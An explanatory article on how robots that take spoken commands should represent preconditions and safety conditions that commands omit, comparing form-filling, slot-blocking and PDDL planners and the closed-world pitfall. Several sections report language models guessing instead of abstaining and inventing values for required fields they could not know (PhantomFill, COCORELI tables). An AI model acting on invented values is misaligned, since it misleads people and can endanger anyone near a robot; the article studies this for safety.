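# How robots should represent the preconditions and human requirements that spoken commands leave out

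## What a spoken command leaves out and why it matters for safety

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language receive commands such as "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel". This command specifies an action, an object and a place, but leaves out which drill to use, how wide the hole should be and how fast to drill. It also leaves out whether the spot is clean, whether a hole is already there, whether a clamp holds the panel, whether somebody's hand is resting on it, and whether the speaker may order the job. A machinist fills in all of this from training and a glance at the bench. A robot needs the same information, so its designers must decide how it should represent these unstated conditions and how it can check them before and while it moves.

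Roboticists call such an instruction an underspecified command because it omits information that the robot needs to act correctly or safely. The drilling command is a close variant of an example in Liu and Zhang's *Generating machine-executable plans from end-user's natural-language instructions* (2016). The problem has not yet arisen for most robots. Around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines for repetitive tasks, so an engineer can settle the details in advance. A robot that takes spoken orders gets new tasks on the spot, often from someone who is not an engineer. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home resident in 2036 who tells a robot, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty", without giving a temperature.

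An execution parameter is a value or condition that must be settled before a step can go ahead, such as the location, the tool or the order of movements. A precondition is an execution parameter that must be true immediately before an action starts, for example that no hole exists at the chosen point. A robot can simply choose some parameters, such as which drill to use, but it has to check a precondition or make it true. For example, it must find out whether a clamp holds the panel, or else fit one.

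A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal: fetch the drill, place the bit at the centre, drill, withdraw. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that work from language, treats VLAs as a separate category from systems that use language for planning. The difference matters for safety because an engineer can attach a check to each step in a planner's list, while a VLA often produces movements without first producing such a list.

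### Ambiguity, omission and infeasibility

A command is ambiguous when it has several readings that lead to different actions, as when two panels lie on the bench. It has an omission when a needed value is missing, such as the width of the hole. It is infeasible when the robot cannot do the job, perhaps because it has no drill or because the centre of the panel is out of reach. The right default for an infeasible command is to hold still, as *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) recommends.

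Whether a command is clear, ambiguous or infeasible depends partly on the robot. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), which sorts commands into these three categories, gives the example "he looks tired, can you help him?", spoken in a room with a coffee machine. The command is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee. A cleaning robot may have no way to comply, and a massage robot would need to ask for more information.

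Omission has no separate class in that scheme or in the more recent one in *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which adds a fourth class, unsafe, for commands that break a safety rule or come from a person not entitled to give them. *CATWAY* gives "Put a bolt in tray 1" as an example of an ambiguous command, in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt. This could equally be called an omission, since the command doesn't specify the type of bolt. Ambiguity and omission overlap whenever the candidates for the missing value are in plain view, but they are distinct when the missing item is a fact about the state of the world. The drilling command, for example, has only one reading, which does not include a clamp on the panel.

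This makes omission the hardest of the three to notice. To measure ambiguity, Park and colleagues query a language model fifteen times, reshuffling the worked examples and the scene description each time, and measure how far the answers differ. In their illustration, the command "pick a block" yields a yellow block, then a red one, then a blue one. A program can detect infeasibility by comparing the command with a list of the robot's tools and skills. But when a command omits a precondition, all fifteen answers could agree on the steps place, drill and withdraw, and the robot could have every skill those steps call for. A program can detect the omission only by checking a separate record of what drilling requires, which the command does not supply.

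Robot planners often miss even the faults that do leave traces. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,250 images of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, and tested six vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, as planners. The best model abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when an instruction named an object that was absent from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description, and otherwise tended to guess. A prompt that expressly allowed abstention raised one robotics model's rate from 18.2% to 90.8% on a subset of the test. But the test set contains no instructions that the robot ought to carry out, so this result doesn't show how many valid instructions the same prompt would block.

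None of the eight categories in that study covers unstated preconditions. The nearest is the false premise, such as an order to turn off a monitor that is already off. That category would cover an order to make a hole in a panel that already has it, but not an order to make one in a panel that is loose.

People also leave out more as tasks involve more manipulations. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed fifty participants demonstrations of 15 tasks and had them write the instruction they would give another person for each, 750 in total. Instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one manipulation and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more. Between these two groups of tasks, the share of required actions, objects and destinations that the instructions mentioned at all fell from 0.95 to 0.74. The share they named outright, so that the listener didn't have to infer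 anything from the scene, fell from 0.89 to 0.27.

Xu and Wu then tested VLAs on 120 tasks. The strongest, π0.5, succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction stated everything, 35.2% when it had to use the camera image to resolve a phrase like "the bin on the left", and 26.9% when the references were missing. Compared with full instructions, missing references reduced its successes by nearly three in ten, while references it could resolve from the image caused a much smaller drop.

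However, these figures probably understate the problem for safety, because the study counts an instruction as complete once it gives the action, the object and the destination. By that measure, "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel" is complete. The study also measures outcomes by task success, so a robot that drilled the hole correctly but a centimetre from someone's thumb would count as successful.

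*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter example: "Bring the bottle to the person." The command contains no dangerous word and breaks no rule, but it doesn't specify what the bottle holds or who the person is. The robot could be bringing water to an adult or drain cleaner to a toddler. When Obi and colleagues tested two rule-based checkers, both approved all ten simulated tasks in which critical information was missing.

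### Four kinds of human requirement

Some of the missing conditions are human requirements, meaning any conditions on people attached to a task. They can be divided into four types. An exclusion condition requires that nobody be within reach of the hazard, so no one may have a hand on the panel while the drill bit turns. An attendance condition requires that a particular person or kind of person be present, such as a supervisor when an apprentice runs the job. An authority condition requires that the command come from someone entitled to give it, so the robot should not drill a hole because a visitor asks for one. A manner condition governs how the robot does the task, such as working slowly near a thin edge.

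The phrase "human requirements" can be misleading because Liu and Zhang use it for conditions on how a task is done, such as "slowly" and "precisely". A robot could meet both of these conditions and still drill through a person's finger.

The four kinds also differ in how long they must hold. The robot can settle authority once, when the order arrives, but exclusion must stay true until the bit stops. Attendance requires the supervisor to stand close enough to watch, while exclusion requires them to stand far enough away to be safe, so a single recorded fact such as "person nearby" cannot represent both.

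### Why exposure decides

Safety engineers already define danger partly in terms of people. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) known as ISO 12100, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard".

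In the drilling example, the turning bit is a hazard whether or not anyone else is in the room. The hazardous situation begins when a colleague reaches over to steady the panel, and the harm is the cut. The command, the drill and the planned sequence of movements are the same as they would be in an empty workshop.

Obi and colleagues express the same definition of a hazardous situation as *Exposed*(p, η, s), where p is a person, η is a hazard and s is the state of the world at that moment. The drilling command supplies at most η, so inspecting its wording alone cannot establish that the plan is safe.

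The chain also helps to sort the missing preconditions. Drilling where a hole already exists spoils a panel, but ISO's definition of harm excludes damage to property. If the panel isn't clamped, the bit can catch it and spin it, endangering anyone beside the bench. Whether a precondition protects only the work or also protects people can therefore depend on who is there.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that a robot near electronics should move a cup of water differently from an empty one, and that whether a delivery is safe depends on who receives it. *SayDo* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, contains eleven tasks set in a laboratory and a family kitchen. Every instruction is harmless by itself, so a filter that checked only the instruction would not detect the danger. The signs of danger are in the sample records, on a label,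 in the layout of the scene or in something the robot has just done, and the only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

ISO asks designers to consider many kinds of people who might come within reach of a machine, including operators of neighbouring machines, office staff who know the site rules but not the machine, and visitors, some of them children, who know neither. The standard also lists supervision and permit-to-work systems, in which somebody must authorise a dangerous job before it starts. These correspond closely to attendance and authority conditions, but ISO counts them as measures for the organisation that uses the machine and places them outside the standard's scope. This made sense when the workplace alone decided who could start a machine. A robot that accepts orders from anyone within earshot needs some way to apply those conditions itself.

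Rare errors also matter, because robots make so many movements. ISO assumes that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

ISO is now revising the standard. A first draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), changes the clause on hazard identification to mention the evolving behaviour of AI. Its list of main changes includes no changes to the definitions of hazard, hazardous situation or harm. A later draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for comment until 14 September 2026.

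### Where the missing conditions could go

Engineers disagree about where a robot should keep the conditions that a spoken command leaves out. Liu and Zhang use a fixed list of execution parameters, and the robot may start a step only when every entry has a value. Classical planning puts the conditions in the planner's model, which specifies preconditions for each action. Obi and colleagues write rules for the whole plan, including conditions that must hold throughout. Another approach uses no written list and relies on the common sense that a large model has learned in training. Machine-safety engineers would move the protection of people from the planner to a separate, certified safety function that can stop the robot whatever the plan.

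## A fixed list of execution parameters that must all be filled

A robot cannot tell from the words "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel" that a clamp is missing. One remedy is to give the robot a form to complete, with the same named fields for every drilling step, including the tool, the location and the preconditions. Anything the speaker leaves out becomes an empty field, which a program can detect without knowing anything about drilling. The check works for every speaker and phrasing. An engineer can read the form before anyone switches the robot on, and if a field stops the robot from starting, its designers can see which one.

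Liu and Zhang gave the idea this form in 2016 with exePlan, a method for manufacturing robots. They published enough detail to work through the drilling command by hand.

### From speech to steps

exePlan first turns speech into a list of steps, which Liu and Zhang call sub-goals. A speech recogniser produces text, and a parser marks the grammatical role of each word and reduces variants such as "drilling" and "drills" to "drill". A classifier then labels each sentence as drilling, cleaning, installing a screw, or none of these. Searching for keywords would not be enough, because "Eh, the drill is missing" contains the right word but orders nothing. The classifier therefore also uses the neighbouring words, their grammatical links and the steps before and after. It learned from 50 sentences that people had labelled by hand and 4,000 that nobody had labelled.

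When an instruction contains several steps, the order in which the speaker mentions them determines the transitions between them. "Drill a hole, then clean off the dust" has two sub-goals, drilling and cleaning, and a transition from the first to the second. The command in the worked example has only one sub-goal, drilling, so it has no transitions.

### The five fields

Each sub-goal then receives five fields: precondition, location, action sequence, tool and human requirements. The instruction fills some of them, and exePlan recommends values for the rest. To collect those values, Liu and Zhang recruited 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These people wrote 2,400 instructions containing about 4,100 relevant sentences. In some questions, Liu and Zhang asked for step-by-step instructions to a robot; in others, they named the five fields and asked people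 to describe each in their own words.

The table lists the values Liu and Zhang published for drilling, what the example command supplies, and what remains undecided even after exePlan has filled every field.

| Field | Published values for drilling | Supplied by the command | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | the point is clean; no hole exists; a human gives an order | the order | whether a clamp holds the panel |
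| Location | upper right; centre; bottom right | centre | which panel, if there are two |
| Action sequence | place, drill, leave | drill | depth and speed |
| Tool | driller; drilling arm; drilling machine | nothing | width of the bit |
| Human requirements | slowly; precisely; keep away from unneeded tools | nothing | whether anyone is within reach |

The published values do include the size of the hole, but as a precondition for installing a screw. A robot using these values would discover that a hole was too narrow only after drilling it.

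An all-or-nothing rule governs the five fields. Count each field as 1 if the robot has satisfied it and 0 if not. The sub-goal has the value 1 only when all five fields are 1, which amounts to multiplying them together:

value(drill) = precondition × location × action × tool × requirements

A single unsatisfied field, such as a missing tool, keeps the drill still, even if the location is perfectly specified and the rest of the plan looks good. From a safety engineer's point of view, this is the scheme's best feature.

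### Hard fields and soft weights

exePlan is more lenient about whole plans. It scores them with a Markov logic network, a set of logical statements that each carry a weight. The network gives a state of affairs x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

where wᵢ is the weight of statement i, nᵢ(x) is the number of times x satisfies that statement, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two situations differ only in one statement of weight w, the situation that satisfies it is e^w times as probable. An infinite weight makes a statement inviolable, and the five fields have infinite weight. The sub-goals and the transitions between them have finite weights, so a plan can break one of these statements and merely lose some of its score. Because the exponential rises with the sum inside it, exePlan can find the best plan by comparing sums of weights.

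Liu and Zhang illustrate this with a job that consists of drilling and then cleaning. Drilling, the transition and cleaning each contribute 0.3, for a total of 0.9. In their experiment, a plan needed a score above 0.5. If a field is empty or the score is too low, exePlan goes back and fills in the missing parameters. It notifies the person who gave the order only if the score is still too low after that, so the person isn't told when exePlan has guessed successfully.

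The weights are soft because people describe the same job in different orders, and a planner that rejected every departure from the standard order would be of little use in a workshop. Some people wipe the surface before drilling and others wipe it afterwards, and the planner should accept either order.

But an additive score is dangerous when the order of steps protects people. If the transition in the example turns out to be infeasible, the plan still scores 0.6 and passes. Liu and Zhang write that all three statements must hold for this task, but a threshold of 0.5 does not enforce that. If an engineer added "fit the clamp before drilling" to the network as another weighted statement, a plan could skip the clamp and still pass on the score from its other steps. Any condition that protects people therefore has to go among the hard fields.

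The learned weights are also hard to reconcile with the test results. Two expert volunteers defined nine statements, three for the sub-goals and six for the transitions, and an algorithm learned how much each one matters to each type of task. For a drilling task, the drilling statement has a weight of 0.243, the transition from cleaning to drilling 0.169, and cleaning itself only 0.009. With these weights, a plan with only drilling scores 0.243 and a plan that cleans the spot first scores 0.421. Both scores are below the threshold, yet every drilling plan in the test passed. The program must have counted more than these statements, perhaps every statement that was feasible in the scene whether or not the plan used it, but Liu and Zhang do not explain how the learned weights relate to the threshold.

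### What rose from 3% to 95%

For the test, 20 new volunteers each described three tasks to Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, in a laboratory. Liu and Zhang compared exePlan with a literal reading, which uses only the information in the speaker's words. On average across the three types of task, 3% of plans were executable under the literal reading and 95% under exePlan. For drilling, the figures were 0% and 100%.

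The 3% figure suggests that hardly anyone states all five fields, even when speaking to a robot in an experiment about instructing robots. The literal method also misidentified many tasks, which may explain some of the failures, but Liu and Zhang attribute the gap mainly to parameters that speakers habitually leave out.

The 95% is harder to interpret because a plan counts as executable when its fields have values and its score exceeds 0.5, and exePlan supplies the missing values itself. The rise therefore mostly measures how reliably the program filled in missing values. Liu and Zhang also report that exePlan extracted parameters with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97, but the recall figure covers only parameters that the volunteers had stated. They give no figure for how often a recommended value suited the panel being drilled, how many holes ended up in the right place, or how close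 anyone stood to the drill bit.

So the experiment measured whether plans were executable, not whether they were safe. Liu and Zhang do not claim to have measured safety, and they leave "human/environmental factors" to future work.

The contents of the fields confirm that the form has little to do with protecting people. The only human requirements are the manner conditions "slowly" and "precisely" and a distance from unneeded tools. In *A Review of Methodologies for Natural-Language-Facilitated Human-Robot Cooperation* (2017), Liu and Zhang list nearly the same five fields but call the human requirements "human preferences", which is a more accurate name. The review gives "robot is far from a human" as an example of a condition that people take for granted when they speak to a robot. The drilling form does not include that condition, so the sub-goal can have the value 1 while a colleague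 is steadying the panel by hand.

Authority fares little better. "When human gives an order" stands among the preconditions, but any spoken command satisfies it, including a visitor's.

These are faults in one form, and an engineer could fix them by adding a field for the clamp and another for people within reach. This is a real advantage over a neural network, which has no list of fields to extend. But Liu and Zhang drew the form's contents from 800 people's answers about what drilling needs, and the published values contain no clamp. Somebody who forgets to mention the clamp in a command may forget it in a questionnaire too.

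### Recommended values and checked values

A filled field can hold something the speaker said, a sensor measured or the program took from its crowd data. The crowd data is usually good enough for filling in the tool, which the robot is free to choose, but not for a precondition. Eight hundred people can tell a robot that the spot must have no hole in it, but not whether the spot on this panel has one.

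exePlan goes some way towards meeting this point. During the test a Kinect, a depth camera, identified the position of the target spot and the state of its surface, so the robot had some evidence about whether the spot was clean. But Liu and Zhang give no rule that keeps the precondition field empty until the camera has looked, and they don't mention using the camera to look for people.

Some later systems get missing information from a person. In *An Innovative Human-Robot Cognitive Coupling in Industrial Robot Control and Manufacturing* (2018), a robot is told to cut a steel beam when its knowledge base contains two saws and no position for the beam. It asks "Which saw do you want me to use?" and then where the beam is, and it proceeds once it has both answers. *Generalizable Skill Learning for Construction Robots with Crowdsourced Natural Language Instructions* (2025) relies on crowd data,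 as exePlan does. The crowd supplies the procedure for its cutting task, but the robot waits during the task for a person at the bench to check that the material is the right one. If it is wrong, the person tells the robot to fetch another piece.

Software can also record whether a condition is measured separately from whether it is approved. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), Holiday Robotics, a company that builds simulated factories for testing robots, describes a program that drafts the conditions for counting a job as complete. A user approves the draft, and a compiler then turns it into executable checks. In one example, the compiler rejected a required condition because it was labeled "unmeasured", even though the simulated user had approved it.

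A drilling form could follow the same rule by storing each value with its source and time. The tool field could then accept a recommendation, while the clamp field would accept only a recent sensor reading or confirmation from someone who had looked at the clamp.

### COCORELI: no action while a field is empty

exePlan fills a blank and carries on. Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025), in *COCORELI*, take the opposite course: the blank stays blank and the system stops. They presented the work at SIGDIAL 2026, a conference on dialogue research. Their starting point is that a language model may notice that an instruction is incomplete and act on it anyway. They argue that noticing the gap and blocking the action should therefore be the same mechanism.

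The design comes from dialogue systems, which have used "slots" for decades to track what a user has and hasn't specified. COCORELI represents each object and action as a record whose fields all start as null (empty). Several modules, all running on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, fill the fields from the instruction. One identifies the part, another works out its coordinates, and a third determines attributes such as its orientation. While a required field is null, the system blocks execution and asks about that field. Bhar and colleagues' conference poster uses the example "Place a screw to the right of the nut". The part and the location are known but the colour is null, so the system asks what colour the screw should be.

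They tested this in a simulated construction game on a 16 by 16 by 16 grid, with screws, nuts, washers and bridges. The game has gravity, and a builder cannot correct a wrong placement. The test included 81 incomplete instructions that described one part and 202 that described two. The table gives the percentages for the two-part instructions.

| System | Noticed the gap | Invented a colour | Invented a location |
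|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 54.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 53.5 | 46.5 | 100 |
| Llama 70B, with the task split into prompts | 98.5 | 44.6 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action | 96.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| COCORELI, on Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5 | 0 | 0 |

The Llama 70B row is the best evidence for the argument. The system detected almost every gap but still filled in a made-up location more than three-quarters of the time, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it could detect missing information.

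Bhar and colleagues group ReAct with the systems that often proceed on incomplete instructions, but it invented a colour in only 3% of cases and a location in half as many. A good prompt on a stronger model came close to what their architecture achieved. The remaining 3% still matters for a power tool, and ordinary program code that blocks execution is easier to trust than a model's usual behaviour. But the comparison doesn't show that prompting fails in general, because the systems ran on different language models, as Bhar and colleagues acknowledge, and the first two couldn't ask questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also several generations old.

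The zeros in the last row follow largely from the design. The system can't act while a field is empty, so it can act on an invented value only if one of its modules writes that value into the field. The design doesn't prevent a field from being filled with the wrong value. In another test, Bhar and colleagues gave complete instructions for building ten shapes, and COCORELI still carried out only 78.6% of the steps correctly, though this was the highest share of any system. It finished five of the ten shapes, while the Llama 70B system finished seven.

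"Precondition" also has a narrower meaning in COCORELI than in the drilling example. Bhar and colleagues require the robot to have a value for each parameter before it acts. One module also checks placements against the rules of the game, such as whether something supports the part, but the simulator provides the position of every part, and a workshop robot doesn't have that information. If the record for drilling had a diameter field, COCORELI would ask how wide the hole should be. It would ask about the clamp only if somebody had included a clamp field, and it would accept the answer "yes" without checking.

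### The fields that newer robots use

Robot designers still write such forms in 2026, and the forms have changed less than the models that fill them. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a household robot's task by its skill, object, location, status and interruptibility, with no field for preconditions or people. If the skill or location is unclear, the robot asks and offers a short list of candidates based on what it can do and where it is.

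Interruptibility is still a useful addition. It specifies whether a new instruction may interrupt a step immediately, may interrupt it only at the next safe point, or must wait until the step is finished. For drilling, the sensible entry would be the next safe point, so that the robot withdraws the bit before doing anything else. Interruptibility covers only new instructions, so the robot needs another way to react to a hand that slides under the bit.

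Other designers prevent the language model from changing the values that protect people. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model fills in a task specification once, before the robot arm moves. If the action, target, destination or quantity is ambiguous, the model must return a marker that asks for clarification. It does not set speeds or safety clearances. Local control software handles the conditions for starting and finishing each skill, such as pouring or inserting a plug. In *MOMO* (2026), a system for teaching and adjusting robot skills, the language model likewise chooses among functions that a developer has validated and fills in their parameters within fixed bounds.

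This division of labour suits the drilling case because a misheard word could change which hole the robot drills but could not push the drill past its permitted speed. However, it cannot establish that nobody is near the panel, since the speed limit applies whether or not somebody is there. A robot can also fail at a task that has been completely specified. In real trials, Ren and colleagues' arm poured water successfully in 24 of 30 attempts and flipped a package in 23 of 30.

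### When a language model completes the form

The most serious recent objection to compulsory fields comes from outside robotics. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen language models questions that nobody could have answered from the material supplied. One question was about the mood of the replies to a social media post that showed 12,400 likes and no replies. Asked in ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2% of trials. When it had to complete a form with a required field for the mood, it invented one in all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models did so every time.

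Adding an "insufficient evidence" option reduced GPT-5.5's rate of invented answers to zero. It helped the nine open-weight models much less, and they still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. When the field was compulsory, an explicit instruction not to infer the mood made no difference to four of the six models Usman tested it on.

The kind of field mattered too. In a second experiment, the form asked about a customer whose call nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 picked a mood from the fixed options in all 20 trials but never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a free-text field. A clamp field with the options "yes" and "no" is a fixed-option field, like the one for mood.

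These results seem to conflict with COCORELI's. Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer in every one of Usman's trials with a form, even when the form gave it an option to avoid doing so, yet COCORELI runs on the same model and invented nothing. COCORELI's narrower prompts may explain part of the difference, and the questions may explain the rest. Nothing about "Place a screw" suggests a colour, whereas a model can guess what people think from thousands of likes. Preconditions are probably more like the second case. A panel that lies flat and still in a camera image looks secure, which would push a model that has to answer yes or no towards yes.

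Usman did not test robots, and newer models may behave better. Still, it is safer to keep the language model from writing to the clamp's field at all. Ordinary code could fill the field using a switch in the clamp. Without a switch, the field would stay empty until someone at the bench had tried to move the panel.

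## Preconditions in the planner's model, with unknown as a third value

exePlan and COCORELI both start from a sentence and look for the fields it left empty. Classical planning, which dates from around 1970, starts from the action. An engineer writes down once what drilling requires, and the planner checks those conditions whenever a plan includes drilling. It makes no difference whether the order was "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel" or "Put another one in the middle". The planner applies the same check when nobody has mentioned drilling, for example when it adds a hole to a plan because somebody asked for a shelf.

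The main argument for keeping preconditions in the planner's model is that they belong to the action rather than to the spoken command, so steps the planner adds itself get the same checks as steps somebody ordered.

### What an action schema contains

The format comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem-solving program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS describes each action by its name and parameters, its preconditions and its effects. Such a description, with blanks for the particular objects, is called an action schema. The effects are facts to add to or delete from the robot's record of the world. Every other fact stays as it was, so an engineer doesn't have to write that drilling a panel leaves the door where it is.

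Planners now commonly share a notation called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, designed it for a planning competition, so that researchers could run different programs on the same problems. They wanted it to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they change, and to leave out advice about which action to choose. In PDDL, the drilling action could look like this:

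```
(:action drill
  :parameters (?p - panel ?x - point ?d - tool)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?p)
                     (holding ?d)
                     (clamped ?p)
                     (not (hole-at ?x))
                     (not (exists (?h - person) (near ?h ?p))))
  :effect (and (hole-at ?x)
               (not (clean ?x))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are the blanks. The command supplies the panel and the point, and the planner picks a tool. The "and" works like the multiplication in exePlan, since one unmet condition rules the action out. The last precondition, that no person is near the panel, is the exclusion condition that exePlan's form lacked. An engineer still has to think of each condition. Whether anyone can think of them all is a separate difficulty, which philosophers and AI researchers call the qualification problem.

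### How a planner uses the schema

The planner starts from the goal, a hole at the centre of the panel. It finds an action whose effects include that fact and fills in the action's parameters. Then it compares each precondition with its record of the current state.

Suppose the clamp is open. The planner searches for an action that has "clamped" among its effects, finds one called fit-clamp, and checks that action's own preconditions, such as having a clamp within reach. If this chain of preconditions ends in facts that already hold, the plan is to fit the clamp, pick up the drill and make the hole. If no action can make a missing condition true, the planner reports that there is no plan, and the robot does not start the drill.

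In *Learning and Executing Re-usable Behaviour Trees from Natural Language Instruction*, Suddrey, Talbot and Maire (2021) showed a simulated wheeled robot filling in steps that a command left out. They typed "ring the bell" when the robot was some distance from the bell and its brakes were locked. The ringing action required the robot to be near the bell, and the driving action required unlocked brakes. When the robot found that it was too far away to ring, it searched its known actions, unlocked the brakes, drove over and rang the bell. They report one scenario and no count of trials, so this shows that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

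A planner treats an unmet precondition as something to fix, which is risky in a workshop, where somebody may have locked the brakes for a reason. Ghallab and colleagues describe an annotation that could help. An engineer can label a precondition "achievable", which lets the planner look for ways to make it true, or "filter", which makes the planner discard the action at once if the condition fails. For drilling, the clamp precondition should be labeled "achievable". An authority condition should be labeled "filter", because a robot that lacks permission to drill shouldn't search for an action that would give it permission.

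### Preconditions that people teach by speech

In the bell-ringing system, experts write the preconditions of the basic actions by hand, and tasks that users teach the robot have none of their own. *Tell me when and why to do it!* (Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that lets an operator add preconditions by speaking to the robot during a task. The robot was searching a building for a red box and could at first enter rooms only through open doors. The operator told it that if it was at a closed door (the precondition) and pushed the door one metre (the action), it would be in the room (the effect). The robot's parser extracted these three parts from the sentence, and the planner restarted with the new action. The robot then pushed its way into closed rooms to continue the search.

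This would suit a workshop, where a supervisor could correct an incomplete schema without reprogramming the robot. But Cantrell and colleagues considered only instructions that extend what the robot can do. They did not test instructions that restrict an action it already has, such as "Never drill an unclamped panel."

Cantrell and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which ten untrained people told the robot how to get into rooms with closed doors. The parser handled seven of the ten answers, and only half of the answers contained anything recognisable as a precondition or an effect. Nobody said how far to push or when to stop, and one person told the robot to push on every wall it found. People apparently leave out conditions when they teach an action, much as they do when they order one. They concluded that operators would need some training.

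### Checking plans that a language model wrote

The schemas are useful even if a language model writes the plan, because a separate program can check each step against them. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the program pauses it and has it write out its plan so far. A standard validator then labels the plan valid, unsafe, or safe but incomplete. The program ends the reasoning if the plan is valid, sends the model a description of the first step that fails if it is unsafe, and lets the model continue if it is incomplete. In the main tests, "unsafe" mostly means that a step breaks a precondition, such as moving a block that has another block on top of it, rather than that it endangers a person.

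Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of model on 500 planning puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which each method produced a valid plan.

| Method | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Check the finished plan, up to three rounds | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Check during reasoning | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Check during reasoning and afterwards | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |
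| Classical planner, no language model | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the gain for the two larger models came from having a checker at all. Checking during reasoning was barely better than checking the finished plan for the 32B model and worse for the 14B model, although doing both worked better than either alone. The models were poor at checking their own plans, revising unsafe ones less than 37% of the time. They also sometimes discarded good plans. In one of the five puzzle types, 84.4% of the 32B model's failures came after it had written a valid plan.

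Despite the result in the bottom row, Xu and colleagues argue that the language model is useful because it can interpret loosely worded tasks, and because some environments come with a validator but no ready-made planner. In one of these environments, a simulated household, the combined method raised the 14B model's success rate from 20% to 69%.

All these results assume that the planner can see the whole state and that the schemas are complete. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover omissions from the model or perception errors. With the drilling schema above, their validator would reject a plan that skipped the clamp. But if the robot had never looked for people, the validator could approve a plan that drilled next to somebody's hand, because of how planners treat missing facts.

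### How a missing record can permit the drill

Most planners use the closed-world assumption, under which any fact not recorded as true is false. planning.wiki, a reference site for PDDL, gives this as the default. The assumption saves a lot of writing, because an engineer describing a panel with a thousand possible drilling points and three holes needs to list only the three holes. It does no harm in a competition puzzle, where the list of true facts is complete by definition.

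A robot's record is incomplete because it contains only what the sensors have picked up and what people have entered. Suppose the robot has just started up and has no information about the clamp or about people. The planner doesn't find "clamped" and treats the panel as loose, so instead of drilling, it fits a clamp or gives up. It also finds no record of a person near the panel and concludes that nobody is there. This condition therefore allows drilling, even though the robot has no more information about people than about the clamp.

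The phrasing of the condition decides which of these happens, as the table shows for a robot with no relevant record.

| How the engineer phrases the condition | Value with no record | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| The panel is clamped | false | blocked |
| The panel is not loose | true | permitted |
| No person is near the panel | true | permitted |
| The area around the panel is clear | false | blocked |

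The first two rows look like the same requirement to an engineer, and so do the last two. The natural way to state an exclusion condition is with "no" or "not", but a condition phrased that way passes even when the robot doesn't know whether it holds.

In the PDDL manual, Ghallab and colleagues show how to write a plan that evacuates friendly forces from an area and then shells it. The precondition for shelling is that no friendly unit is in the area. Under the closed-world assumption, a planner with no report of where the friendly units are would count this precondition as satisfied.

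A planner that uses preconditions doesn't have to treat missing facts as false. In the design that Nilsson and Fikes described in 1970, an action applies only if the program can prove its precondition from the recorded facts. An empty record doesn't prove that nobody is near the panel, so their program would not have drilled. PDDL has optional settings that restore this stricter rule, but planning.wiki rates planners' support for them as "Poor/None".

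*Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000), which defines a later version of the language, removed negative preconditions from the simplest class of actions. This pushed engineers towards the safer phrasing, apparently by accident. An engineer using that class could not write "no person near" and would have to write something like "area clear", which counts as false until somebody records it as true. The protection would disappear if the engineer entered "area clear" as a starting fact to get the planner to run.

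Rewriting every protective condition in positive form is worth doing, but it creates a problem if conditions can only be true or false. "Area clear" is then false both when a colleague is leaning over the panel and when the robot hasn't looked. The planner can't distinguish these cases, so the robot may ask people to step back when no one is there, or report that the job is impossible when a quick look would have shown whether the area was clear.

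### A third value and an action for finding out

The fix is to let each fact be true, false or unknown. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) does this in a way that works with ordinary planners, by replacing each fact with two others, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither holds, the fact is unknown. For the area around the panel, the two facts could be "known-clear" and "known-occupied".

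This makes the closed-world assumption harmless, because the facts now describe what the robot knows. If the record doesn't contain "known-clear", the robot doesn't know that the area is clear, so treating "known-clear" as false is correct.
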